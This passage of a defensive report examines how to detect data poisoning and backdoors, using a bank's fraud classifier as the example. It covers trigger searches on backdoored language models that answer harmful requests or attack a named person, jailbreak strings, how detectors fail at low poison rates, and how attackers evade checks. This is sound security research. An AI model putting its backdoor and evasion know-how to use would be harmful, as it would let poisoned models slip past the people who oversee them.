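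The value of a pass also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose one model in 100 is poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. Only about 8% of the models it flags would be poisoned. A pass would lower the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.1%, but only if the attack resembled those used to measure the scanner's detection rate.

To use weight analysis, the bank would first need clean and poisoned versions of its own classifier. At three hours a run, training 100 of each would take 600 hours. Trigger inversion needs fewer examples, and TrojAI's teams adapted most of their methods to work with little training data. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Reese and colleagues recommend using scanning alongside provenance checks, input filtering and monitoring after release, because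 no single safeguard is enough.

### Searching language models for a trigger

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because nobody can search all the text that might serve as a trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), released in July, tests searches for triggers on about 800 backdoored models built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, turn negative in tone, or criticise a particular person. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison.

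In the most successful search, a simple look-up, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They instead produced jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

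The look-up had two advantages that a real defender would lack. Hughes and colleagues always included the real trigger among the candidates, and they inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger in training. One look-up also requires about 3.6 million responses from the model, and with two-token triggers, the same 24,000 tokens would give 576 million candidates.

A candidate's high rank was not always good evidence that it was the trigger, either. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the real trigger hardly stood out. In another model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that being this easy to manipulate is itself a warning sign, and a release team could reasonably reject such a model without finding a trigger.

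To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect the behaviour in question, such as refusing a harmful request. They call this strength σ₁ and calculate, for each candidate c,

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the part of the model that normally produces the behaviour. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false leads and kept nearly all real triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a limit of 0.70, so the 0.80 limit needs testing on new models.

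Some backdoors have no trigger word. In the attack on a particular person, the model responds to the subject of the conversation, so a defender who doesn't suspect that person has little chance of finding the backdoor. The strongest such backdoor worked 100% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model. Backdoors tied to a concept can be easier to find because they also respond to related concepts. One trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so testing either of those names would have exposed it.

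The backdoors changed average scores on four standard benchmarks by no more than about 2.5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, some scores moved by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but they measured the shifts against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

After a clean look-up, a release team could conclude that none of the strings it tried, in the positions it tried, strongly produced the behaviour it was looking for. The bank could draw a much broader conclusion about its fraud classifier, because a payment has a limited number of fields. With 20 fields of 50 possible values each, there are 475,000 pairs of values from different fields. Writing each pair into 200 confirmed frauds would take 95 million predictions, which is feasible for a small classifier.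 Some pairs would lead to approval for legitimate reasons, such as a merchant with almost no fraud, so an analyst would still have to check the highest-ranked pairs against the payment records.

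## Installing a detector in a company's pipeline

In an experiment, researchers know that the data is poisoned and can wait for the results. The bank gets about a million new payments a week, doesn't know whether any are poisoned, and needs a working classifier whatever the detector reports. To use a detector regularly, the bank has to supply its inputs, make room for it in the schedule, and assign someone to act on the results.

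### What each kind of detector needs

The table compares the detectors from earlier sections. Times for the bank assume three hours per training run, as before.

| Detector | Labels | Trusted set | Model | What someone has to set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and drift checks | no | no, but earlier batches | none | rules and alert limits | one pass through the data |
| Confident learning | yes | no | usually four, trained on parts of the suspect data | how many examples to remove | about 9 hours at the bank |
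| Tests of each supplier | yes | yes | one trained on all the data, and one without each supplier | how to group rows, and what drop in accuracy counts | 123 hours for 40 suppliers |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | yes | no | one trained on the suspect data | expected share of poison, or a rule for suspicious groups | one training run, plus scoring |
| SCR | yes | 30 examples per class | one trained on the suspect data | limit for flagging a class | one training run, plus scoring |
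| SAGE | only for verified examples | yes, including confirmed poison | one trained on a separate, similar dataset | which examples to verify | 4 minutes for 50,000 images |
| Perplexity filter | no | clean text to set the threshold | an existing language model | threshold | one pass through the text |
| GradSentry | answers to each question | no | the language model to be fine-tuned | little, since it sets its own threshold | 0.5 to 1.5 hours per 100,000 examples |
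| TraceGuard | captions | no | CLIP | which embedding model to use | 0.5 to 1 hour per 100,000 pairs |
| Semgrep | no | no | none | which unsafe patterns to look for | no training |
| Weight analysis of a finished model | no | clean and poisoned reference models | the finished model | recalibration when training settings change | 600 hours of preparation at the bank |

Most of these detectors would not suit the bank. SCR cannot flag either class when there are only two, SAGE needs confirmed poison, and several others work only on text, code or captioned images. The bank could run schema and drift checks, confident learning and supplier tests. It could also use activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE if its classifier is a neural network.

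Spectral signatures and SPECTRE don't need a trusted set, but both require the share of poisoned data as an input, which the bank would have to guess. Building a trusted set of 2,000 verified payments for the supplier tests would take staff 167 hours at five minutes per payment, and the bank would have to keep adding newly verified payments as fraud changes.

Training a model on the suspect data is a small expense for the bank, but the developer of a large language model might have to pay for a whole pretraining run before finding out that the data was bad. Such a developer needs methods that work before training, and can keep the methods that require training a model first for smaller fine-tuning datasets.

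### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Companies can already download software for several of these methods, including Cleanlab, TensorFlow Data Validation and Semgrep. For detectors designed specifically to find poison, an established free option is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library for attacking, testing and defending models. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module contains four:

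| ART's detector | Works with | What the user supplies besides the model, data and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | neural networks | a rule for choosing the suspicious cluster |
| Spectral signatures | neural networks | the expected share of poison |
| Provenance | any classifier ART supports | the source of every row and, if available, trusted validation data |
| Reject on Negative Impact | any classifier ART supports | labelled validation data |

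If the bank's classifier is built from decision trees, it can use only the last two.

The bank should not rely on ART's default settings. For spectral signatures, the default expected share of poisoned data is 33%, and ART, like the original method, flags one and a half times the expected share. It would therefore flag 49.5% of each class, or about 495,000 of the bank's million payments. With the expected share set to 0.1%, it would flag 1,500.

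One of ART's rules for activation clustering marks the smaller cluster in every class as poisonous, even if the data is clean. ART can also run the recheck that Chen and colleagues found most reliable, but only if the user sets a threshold.

ART also includes a basic repair tool. If the company knows the true labels of the poisoned examples, ART can train the model further on them until the backdoor's success rate falls to a chosen limit, 1% by default.

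Recent releases of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) have added little against poisoning. Version 1.17.0 fixed a bug in the activation and spectral detectors, according to Safety CLI's *adversarial robustness toolbox* page. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* and *ART 1.20.0* list no new poison detector. The main additions in those two versions were attacks that fool trained models, a detector for such attacks, a new robustness score and support for more object detection models. A company that wants SPECTRE, SCR or TraceGuard has to get the code elsewhere or write it.

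Version 1.20.1 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) came out in July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The page listed 27,716 downloads in 30 days, but these include downloads by automated testing systems, so they don't show how many companies use ART. In October 2026, the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page on the Linux Foundation's LFX Insights rated the project's health as "fair", with 43 points out of 65. Three active maintainers could approve changes, and the median response time was 30 days. The project was active, according to the page, but its pace of development lowered the score.

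ART also has security flaws. *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, which the US National Vulnerability Database published in May 2026, describes one in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning pipelines. The component loads model files in a way that can execute code hidden inside them. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* page describes another flaw in the same component, which executes text that a user enters as a setting. Both flaws affect ART versions up to 1.20.1.

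These flaws are a particular problem in software that companies might use to check models they don't trust, because an attacker who can replace the model file could take over the machine that tests it. The poison detectors don't have these flaws, so a company can leave out the Kubeflow component and run the rest on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

### Where the detectors run, and who decides

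The bank could arrange its checks like this:

| Stage | Check | What it passes on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | hashes, signatures, schema and drift checks | an accepted batch or an alert | data engineer on duty |
| Cleaning | confident learning | a list of doubtful labels | fraud investigators |
| Trial training | spectral signatures or SPECTRE | a score for each payment | data scientist and an investigator |
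| Supplier review | accuracy with and without each supplier | a change in accuracy per supplier | manager responsible for the classifier |
| Before release | tests on verified payments and possible triggers | error rates and suspicious combinations | the same manager, with the security team |

The trial training adds a second training run, because the bank has to train again after removing suspect payments. Confident learning and the two training runs take about 15 hours, which leaves most of the week for people to review the results. The supplier tests take another 123 hours, so the bank might run them monthly, or only for new suppliers.

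The bank also has to match each result to the right payment. ART's detectors return a list of ones and zeros in the same order as the training rows, with zero meaning poisoned. If another script has shuffled or filtered the rows in the meantime, the bank will quarantine the wrong payments, so it should attach each result to the payment's permanent identifier straight away.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine learning pipelines, assigns security duties to eight roles. For example, data engineers defend the data as it enters, and a specialist security engineer leads the response to incidents. However, a table in the paper lists knowledge of attacks on machine learning under the data engineer, while the text makes it the data scientist's speciality. Because a list of roles can be ambiguous in this way, a company that copies one also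 needs to name the person who decides on each kind of flag.

Staffing limits how many flags the bank can handle. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 payments a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take 833 hours, the work of about 21 full-time reviewers. Two reviewers could check 960 a week, so the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. Reviewers could cover more by sorting the flags into groups. If 300 flagged payments share a merchant and an unusual combination of fields, calling a few of the customers may be enough to decide how to handle all 300.

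The bank also needs a rule for flagged data that nobody has ruled on by the time training starts. If it trains on that data anyway, an attacker benefits whenever the reviewers are busy. Leaving out a few hundred payments for a week does little harm. If a detector flags a large supplier's whole batch, it may be better to keep last week's classifier, although that classifier will miss the newest kinds of fraud. Whoever makes that choice should not be under pressure to release a new model on time.

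### How engineers treat data-quality alerts

A new detector would add to the alerts engineers already receive. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. They recruited the engineers in 2021 and 2022 and asked about running models in general, not about attacks. The engineers' companies ranged from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000 and included banking, finance and cybersecurity firms.

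Engineers commonly set alerts on every input and prediction, for example to warn of missing values. Many alerts went off while the model was working well. One engineer at a large company estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one that had been critical, years earlier. Some teams silenced alerts because too many were false alarms, and so risked missing real problems.

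Choosing the limits was also hard. An engineer at a cloud computing company said the difficulty was that "no one knows how to set those predicate values" (the conditions that trigger an alert), not the software. When the person who had chosen them left, colleagues struggled to interpret them. Some teams tried commercial monitoring services instead, but found the statistics hard to understand or act on.

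Six engineers described rotas that made one person responsible for a model, usually for a week or two at a time. At one company, new engineers panicked during their first two turns because they did not know where to look, so they now start by shadowing a colleague. The same company was working on a model to hide the kinds of alerts that engineers had rarely acted on.

Such a filter would be dangerous to use on a poison detector's alerts. If poisoning is rare, nearly all of those alerts will be false, and the filter will learn to hide them. The bank should exempt these alerts and send them to someone who understands them. It could also occasionally add a few known poisoned payments to a test copy of a batch, to see whether the person on duty responds.

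Shankar and colleagues found that some practices a company needs after detecting poisoned data were already common among the teams they studied. Ten engineers described releasing new models in stages, often to a growing share of customers, and five kept older or simpler models to fall back on. A staged release limits the damage from a model that makes obvious mistakes, but it will not reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits to use it until everyone has the new model.

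### What practitioners know about poisoning

Four studies asked practitioners more directly about attacks on machine learning. All had small samples, and even the newest contains partly old evidence.

In the earliest study, published in 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of these organisations lacked tools to protect their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. The people Kumar and colleagues interviewed were most worried about poisoning and model theft.

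For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two large multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risks. The paper gives the interview dates as April to July 2019 but reports that the interviews had to be held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so they probably took place in 2020.

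The team asked participants to draw their pipelines and mark where an attack could happen. Many confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. One participant took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python software. Another thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud security, although poisoned data can arrive in user uploads. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four thought the problem was someone else's responsibility.

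Bieringer and colleagues also found that some companies unknowingly use measures that make poisoning harder. For example, three participants had people check data or predictions for other reasons. A company asked whether it defends against poisoning may therefore understate its protection.

Mink and colleagues looked for the reasons why companies don't use defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence. Only one had tested a model for such attacks before release, and nobody monitored a model for them afterwards. The team identified three barriers:

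- Practitioners have little reason or opportunity to learn about attacks. Their employers, clients and courses rarely require it, and much of the detailed material is in research papers that they find hard to read or apply.
- They cannot judge how vulnerable their systems are. They test for accuracy and unusual inputs, and some hold mistaken beliefs about what an attacker needs.
- Their companies are not organised to deal with the problem. Nobody is clearly responsible, teams work separately, and defences compete with deadlines, budgets and accuracy.

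A detector is harder to install when separate teams handle the data and the models. One participant trained models on whatever data the client supplied and did little work on the data itself. Another prepared data without knowing much about the models that would use it. Spectral signatures need the trained model, and a supplier test also needs provenance records, so the two groups would have to share what they have.

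Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues said they would look for defences in the libraries and cloud services they already used. None knew of any such tools, although ART was already available. Some would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious, but one who built financial models expected a bank to refuse because errors cost it money. The study was not designed to measure how common these views are. Its participants were freelancers aged 23 to 37, and views at a large company with a dedicated security team may be quite different.

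Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in machine learning or security for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They published the results in February 2026 but recruited some of the respondents at a conference in 2023. Five of the 12 had found security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, five thought poisoning the training data was the attack that best described the danger.

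The survey found that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a pattern, were 0.017 and 0.035 for security, and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning. This is weak evidence, because with only 12 people, one different answer could move a p-value across the usual threshold of 0.05. Some reported percentages, such as 68%, also don't correspond to a whole number of people out of 12.

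Kakkad and colleagues cite another study, of 72 practitioners, that also found low awareness of security threats. Together, the studies suggest that few companies were using poison detectors when the interviews took place, but they cannot show what share of companies use them in December 2026.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

Two respondents in Kakkad and colleagues' survey thought companies could avoid attacks with basic security. There is a good case for this view, since a company needs access controls, signatures and backups anyway, and they also protect it from theft and accidents. They do not require anyone to sort through thousands of doubtful examples every week.

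System design can also limit the harm from undetected poison. The bank could require a second check on every large payment, whatever the classifier predicts. A backdoor that approved large payments would then be much less useful to an attacker. Engineers already put fixed rules around unreliable models. One engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed blocked any chatbot reply that mentioned a time, because the model had no information about when the business was open. A rule like this works whether the model is wrong by accident or because of an attack.

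The main weakness of ordinary security is that it does not stop people who have permission to contribute data. At the bank, that includes every customer. Mink and colleagues cite two real attacks through permitted channels. One poisoned VirusTotal so that it classified harmless files as malware, and the other targeted Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. A participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study, whose company let the public upload images, was not worried about poisoning because the company had seen few attempts to abuse the feature.

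These cases show that attackers can use permitted channels, but not that a detector would have stopped them. Microsoft could have avoided Tay's behaviour by designing it to learn only from reviewed messages. A detector might also have failed, as the defences that Yang, Wang and colleagues tried against false antivirus labels usually did.

Ordinary security and design changes should therefore come first. A detector is most likely to be worth its cost where a company must accept data from strangers and cannot cheaply limit what a poisoned model could do. At the bank, this applies mainly to small payments, because checking each one a second time would cost too much, but an attacker with a backdoor could make thousands of them.

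### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 10 sets rules for managing training data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning, and requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. Neither article specifies a detector or the share of poisoned data a company has to catch.

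The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a company should check which date is in force for its system. The bank's fraud classifier is probably not covered, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A classifier that decides who gets a loan would have to comply.

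NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning is voluntary guidance. It describes several kinds of defence and mentions activation clustering as an example, but does not set a detection rate that companies must reach. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises companies to track data provenance, verify hashes, use digital signatures and look for anomalies before training, but does not prescribe a particular poison detector or a minimum detection rate.

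Cloud providers give more practical instructions. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* rates the risk of not protecting against poisoning as high. It tells customers to use trusted sources, record who changed the data and when, look for outliers and wrong labels, and watch for drift. It also tells them to compare each new model with earlier ones on the same test data, and to keep old versions of data and models so that they can restore them. For several steps it recommends AWS products, such as SageMaker Model Monitor for drift, but it names no detector designed for poisoning.

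AWS also tells customers to set performance thresholds but doesn't suggest any figures, so a company could follow every step and still release a model with a backdoor. The bank has to choose its own thresholds. It could start from the 960 flags that two reviewers can check in a week, and from the smallest number of poisoned payments that creates a backdoor in a test copy of its classifier.

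## What a trial in industry would need to show

Before relying on a poison detector, a company needs evidence that it stops attacks on the company's own data at an affordable cost. A trial could provide this if it reproduced the conditions that make detection hard in practice, above all how rare poisoned data is.

### 250 poisoned records among 10 million

Consider a dataset of 10 million records, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, close to SCR's averages on CIFAR-10, would give these counts:

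| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 245 | 5 | 250 |
| Clean | 199,995 | 9,799,755 | 9,999,750 |

Of the 200,240 flagged records, 245 would be poisoned, a precision of about 0.12%, so a reviewer would check more than 800 records for every poisoned one. At five minutes each, the review would take 16,687 hours, or about four years' work for the bank's two reviewers. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0025% for true alarms to equal false ones.

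Common benchmarks are too small to show that a detector achieves such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean records, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A trial would therefore need about 120,000 clean records with no false alarms, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

ROC curves, a popular way to present results, also hide the problem. They plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and neither depends on how common poison is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with one attack for every 100 normal cases, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is too low for many security uses. Poison is much rarer in the dataset above, which has about 40,000 clean records for each poisoned one.

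Screening whole sources first can improve the sum. Suppose the 10 million records come from 1,000 sources of equal size, and all the poison is in one of them:

| Records the detector examines | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 sources | 245 | 199,995 | 0.12% | 16,687 hours |
| Ten suspicious sources, including the poisoned one | 245 | 1,995 | 10.9% | 187 hours |
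| The poisoned source alone | 245 | 195 | 55.7% | 37 hours |

The gain depends on picking the right source. If the screening step includes that source four times out of five, average recall falls from 98% to 78%, because the poison never reaches the detector in the remaining cases. If an attacker spreads 250 records over 250 accounts, no single account looks suspicious. Screening by class, as SCR does, would hardly help the bank even if SCR worked with two classes, because 99% of the bank's payments are in the "legitimate" class. A trial should report the combined recall of the screening step and the detector.

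High recall is still valuable, because an attacker who needs to get 250 records past this detector has to submit 12,500. Whether that stops him depends on how much data he can supply. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, estimate that for a language model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker could beat even a filter that catches 99.9% of poison by poisoning about 0.0003% of the data. At the bank, making 12,500 payments would require many accounts or heavy activity on a few.

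### How much data an outsider can alter

Published attacks often assume more access than outsiders have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker also needs to submit inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of respondents allowed outsiders both kinds of access.

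An outsider can also alter public data before the company collects it. Among respondents who described their training data as inaccessible, at least 42% took some of it from public sources and 47.1% took none. These percentages fit a group of 121 people, but 194 people (71.6% of 271) described their data that way, so the percentages may not cover all of them.

Grosse and colleagues compared the survey with earlier research. In that research, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning that lowers accuracy altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, as did 20 of 32 papers on backdoors. By their estimate, fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. Most used either less or much more. An attacker could probably change only part of this public data, since he is unlikely to control every public source that a company uses.

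The survey may undercount attackers like the bank's outsider. Its questions distinguished data that employees and clients can access from data that anyone can access. A bank's customers create its training data by making payments, even though they cannot open the database. Members of the public cannot contribute at all. Only 4.8% of respondents worked in finance or insurance, and most were from Europe and North America. Respondents described their own systems, so they could report only the routes they knew about.

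A trial should therefore base the attacker's budget on how much data each channel permits. The bank can find out how many payments a new account can make in a week, how many accounts one person could plausibly open, and how many rows each supplier sends. It can then test several amounts of poisoned data within those limits.

Company data also differs in shape from the data in most experiments. More than half of the respondents had between 10 and 1,000 features per example, while even a small CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072. One of the two most common combinations was 10 to 100 features with 100,000 to 100 million records, which fits the bank's payments. Grosse and colleagues knew of no in-depth research on the security of such data. A detector's results on photos are weak evidence of how well it would work on data like the bank's.

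### Simple attacks and the cost of stopping them

Real attackers often prefer simple methods to the mathematical optimisation in research papers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined web pages that imitated well-known companies to steal passwords. A commercial detector had been unsure about 9,174 pages in July 2022, and the team went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool it. The common tricks were to change the style of a company's name, blur its logo or crop the image.

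These attackers were trying to fool a finished model, not to poison its training data. The team also could not rule out that some had used more advanced methods. Still, a trial that included only attacks from research papers could miss the most likely ones. The bank should also test crude attacks, such as a group of accounts that repeat one payment pattern.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook blocks spam. Checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity run before a classifier assesses the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check caught him. At the bank, identity checks and limits on new accounts might stop some poison before any detector runs. The trial team should send its test attacks through copies of those checks, or it will credit the detector with stopping any attacks that the checks would have blocked first.

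Even an effective detector may cost more than it saves. Following the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues that security decisions should weigh costs for both sides, the bank could compare

p · d · L with C

where p is the yearly chance of an attack that would succeed without the detector, d is the share of such attacks that the detector stops, L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the detector's yearly cost. If staff and computing cost $250,000 a year, a successful attack would cost $5 million, and the detector stops 70% of attacks, it pays for itself only if p is above about 7%. A trial can measure C and give an estimate of d, but it cannot measure p. The bank would have to judge that from its history of fraud and from what happens to similar companies.

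The effort an attack requires affects p, and computing time alone is a poor measure of that effort. In a 2021 competition to get past password-theft detectors, the winning team of two submitted only 320 queries but took 42 days. A person working alone came third with 608 queries in 12 days. A trial team should record how many hours each attack takes to design and whether it requires special expertise.

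### Why published scores do not carry over

An attack that works in its inventors' experiment may fail in a company's pipeline. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reproduced four attacks on image classifiers and then changed the test conditions. Under conditions close to the original ones, one attack succeeded in 92% of trials and another in 88%. With a more common training method and routine random flips and crops of the training images, those rates fell to 51% and 19%. Merely mirroring the picture the attacker wanted the model to misclassify reduced the first attack's success rate to 7%.

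They also varied the dataset size while holding the poisoned share at 1%. Success rates changed, but with no consistent trend across the attacks. Two studies that both poison 1% of their data may therefore pose quite different problems for a detector. A trial report should give the number of poisoned records and the dataset size as well as the percentage, and the team should test more than one combination.

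If a test attack would have failed anyway, a detector that removes its poison has prevented nothing. The bank's trial team therefore has to train a model on the unfiltered data and confirm that the attack works before crediting the detector.

Detection results can also depend on how much poison there is. In December 2025, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested methods that scan finished image classifiers for backdoors. They used roughly the smallest poisoned share that still made each attack work well. For a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, that was 0.1%, or about 50 images. The table compares their results with those that the detectors' developers had reported at a share of 5%:

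| Detector | Backdoors found at 5% poison | Backdoors found at 0.1% poison | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 95% | 54% | 48% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 100% |

BTI-DBF flagged every clean model, so its 72% detection rate is little evidence that it can tell backdoored models from clean ones. (The rate is below 100% because a detection counted only if the method also identified the attacker's target class.) With a stricter threshold, it still flagged 60% of clean models and found only 12% of the backdoors.

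The figures for 5% poisoning come from other experiments, so the share of poisoned data may not explain the whole difference. The 2025 tests were small, with ten clean and ten poisoned models per setting, each scanned five times. The backdoors could be detected, since the best of the team's own methods found 92% of the same backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean models. A company would need to test a detector at the poison levels the company expects, because it can't infer those results from a score at 5%.

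Some published scores are too high because of how researchers tested. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that each had at least three of ten common faults. For example, some researchers choose a threshold after seeing the test results, or train on data newer than the test data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the list for researchers working with companies and adds that a test of an attacked model must include an adversary who adapts to the defence.

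### The closest studies so far

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a trial that tested a poison detector alongside a live pipeline and measured its effect on the finished model, though some may have run such trials privately. Two academic studies each cover part of the task.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated an attack on a malware detector that keeps training on newly collected files. The attacker had partial knowledge of the system. The detector used LightGBM, which builds decision trees, so it is closer to many companies' models than a neural network for photos would be. Small changes to the files substantially reduced the share of malware it caught. A filter made of several similar models identified up to 95.6% of the poisoning attempts and kept most legitimate files. The 95.6% figure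 is the best result rather than the average, and the same team designed both the attack and the defence.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ran a detector on CC3M, a real dataset of about three million captioned images from the web in which nobody had planted poison. Their method compares how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours lie from theirs. It found 798 copies of a picture of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the data, which acted as an accidental backdoor. The same backdoor was present in a popular open model. Scanning a dataset of this size took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards.

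The cake shows that a detector can find a real fault in ordinary data, even without an attacker. It doesn't give the detector's recall on CC3M, because nobody knows how many other faults the detector missed. To measure recall, a trial has to add poison at known locations.

### A trial at the bank, step by step

The bank should first write down which detector it will test, how it will set the threshold, and what result would justify installing it. It could set the threshold on eight earlier weeks of payments so that the detector flags about 960 a week, which is as many as two reviewers can check. The threshold then stays fixed for the test weeks. If the bank adjusted it afterwards to match the number of test examples, it would give the detector the same advantage that Furukawa and Oprea gave their filters.

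During the trial, the detector runs on a copy of each week's data, and its flags do not affect the live classifier. This protects customers if the detector deletes the wrong payments from the data. Reviewers still investigate the flags as they would in normal use, so the bank can measure how much work this takes. If they find signs of a real attack, the bank should respond at once and record the interruption to the trial.

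Most of the copied data consists of real payments with no known poison. The bank counts a flagged real payment as a false alarm unless an investigation shows otherwise. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged payments. If they check 1,000 and find none poisoned, up to 0.3% of the unflagged payments could still be poisoned, or 3,000 in a million.

A separate team then adds test examples to the copy and keeps a sealed list of their identifiers. Neither the reviewers nor the people running the detector should see this list, just as TrojAI kept its test models hidden. The examples must be harmless, which the bank can ensure by using a trigger that its live systems would reject anyway, never releasing a model trained on the copy, and deleting the copy afterwards.

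The marks must also be invisible to the detector. Arp and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that learns to recognise the network region from which most attacks in its data came, instead of the attacks. Similarly, if every test payment had an account number from an unused range, the poison detector could find the examples without recognising poison. The test identifiers should therefore look like ordinary ones.

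The number of different attacks in a trial matters more than the number of poisoned examples in each. A detector that recognises one attack's trigger may catch nearly all 250 examples of that attack and none of another. Even a detector that stops all ten attacks in a trial could fail against up to 26% of similar attacks, at the 95% confidence level. The mix should include false labels, clean-label attacks and crude repetition, each tested with perhaps 50, 250 and 1,000 examples.

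At least one attack should come from a team that knows the detector and its threshold. For such exercises on AI companies' systems, Banerjee and Aarne propose that the attackers work on a replica of the pipeline, first with full access and knowledge of the defences, then with fewer advantages in each round. At the bank, the last round would give them only the access and knowledge of a customer or supplier. The results would show how much knowledge an attacker needs to evade the detector.

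Someone other than the detector's developers should design the attacks. Yang, Miller and Kesidis designed an attack against their own method, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", and the method still found at least 90% of the backdoors. Such a test is better than none, but an outside team would have more reason to keep looking for a weakness.

The bank should repeat the trial over perhaps 12 weekly retraining cycles. This would cover staff absences and changes in customers' spending, and give the attackers time to try slow poisoning, such as 25 examples a week for ten weeks. Some weeks should contain no test poison so that reviewers do not learn to expect it. The bank also has to wait for customers to dispute fraudulent payments before it calculates final accuracy, because these disputes will change some labels after the last cycle.

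### Models to train for comparison

Finding poisoned records is only useful if it improves the finished model. For each test, the bank would train models on six versions of the data:

| Test poison | Cleaning | What the model is for |
|---|---|---|
| no | the bank's usual cleaning | a normal model to compare with the others |
| no | usual cleaning and the detector | to measure the harm the detector does when nobody attacks |
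| yes | none | to check that the attack works |
| yes | usual cleaning | to see what existing checks already stop |
| yes | usual cleaning and random removal | to see whether deleting any data would help |
| yes | usual cleaning and the detector | to see what the detector adds |

Random removal should delete as many payments with each label as the detector does. Otherwise the two models might differ because one was trained on fewer examples of fraud. If the detector removes 960 payments from a million, random removal would on average delete less than one of 250 poisoned payments. The comparison is more informative for a detector that removes a large share of the data, as TraceGuard did even with some clean datasets.

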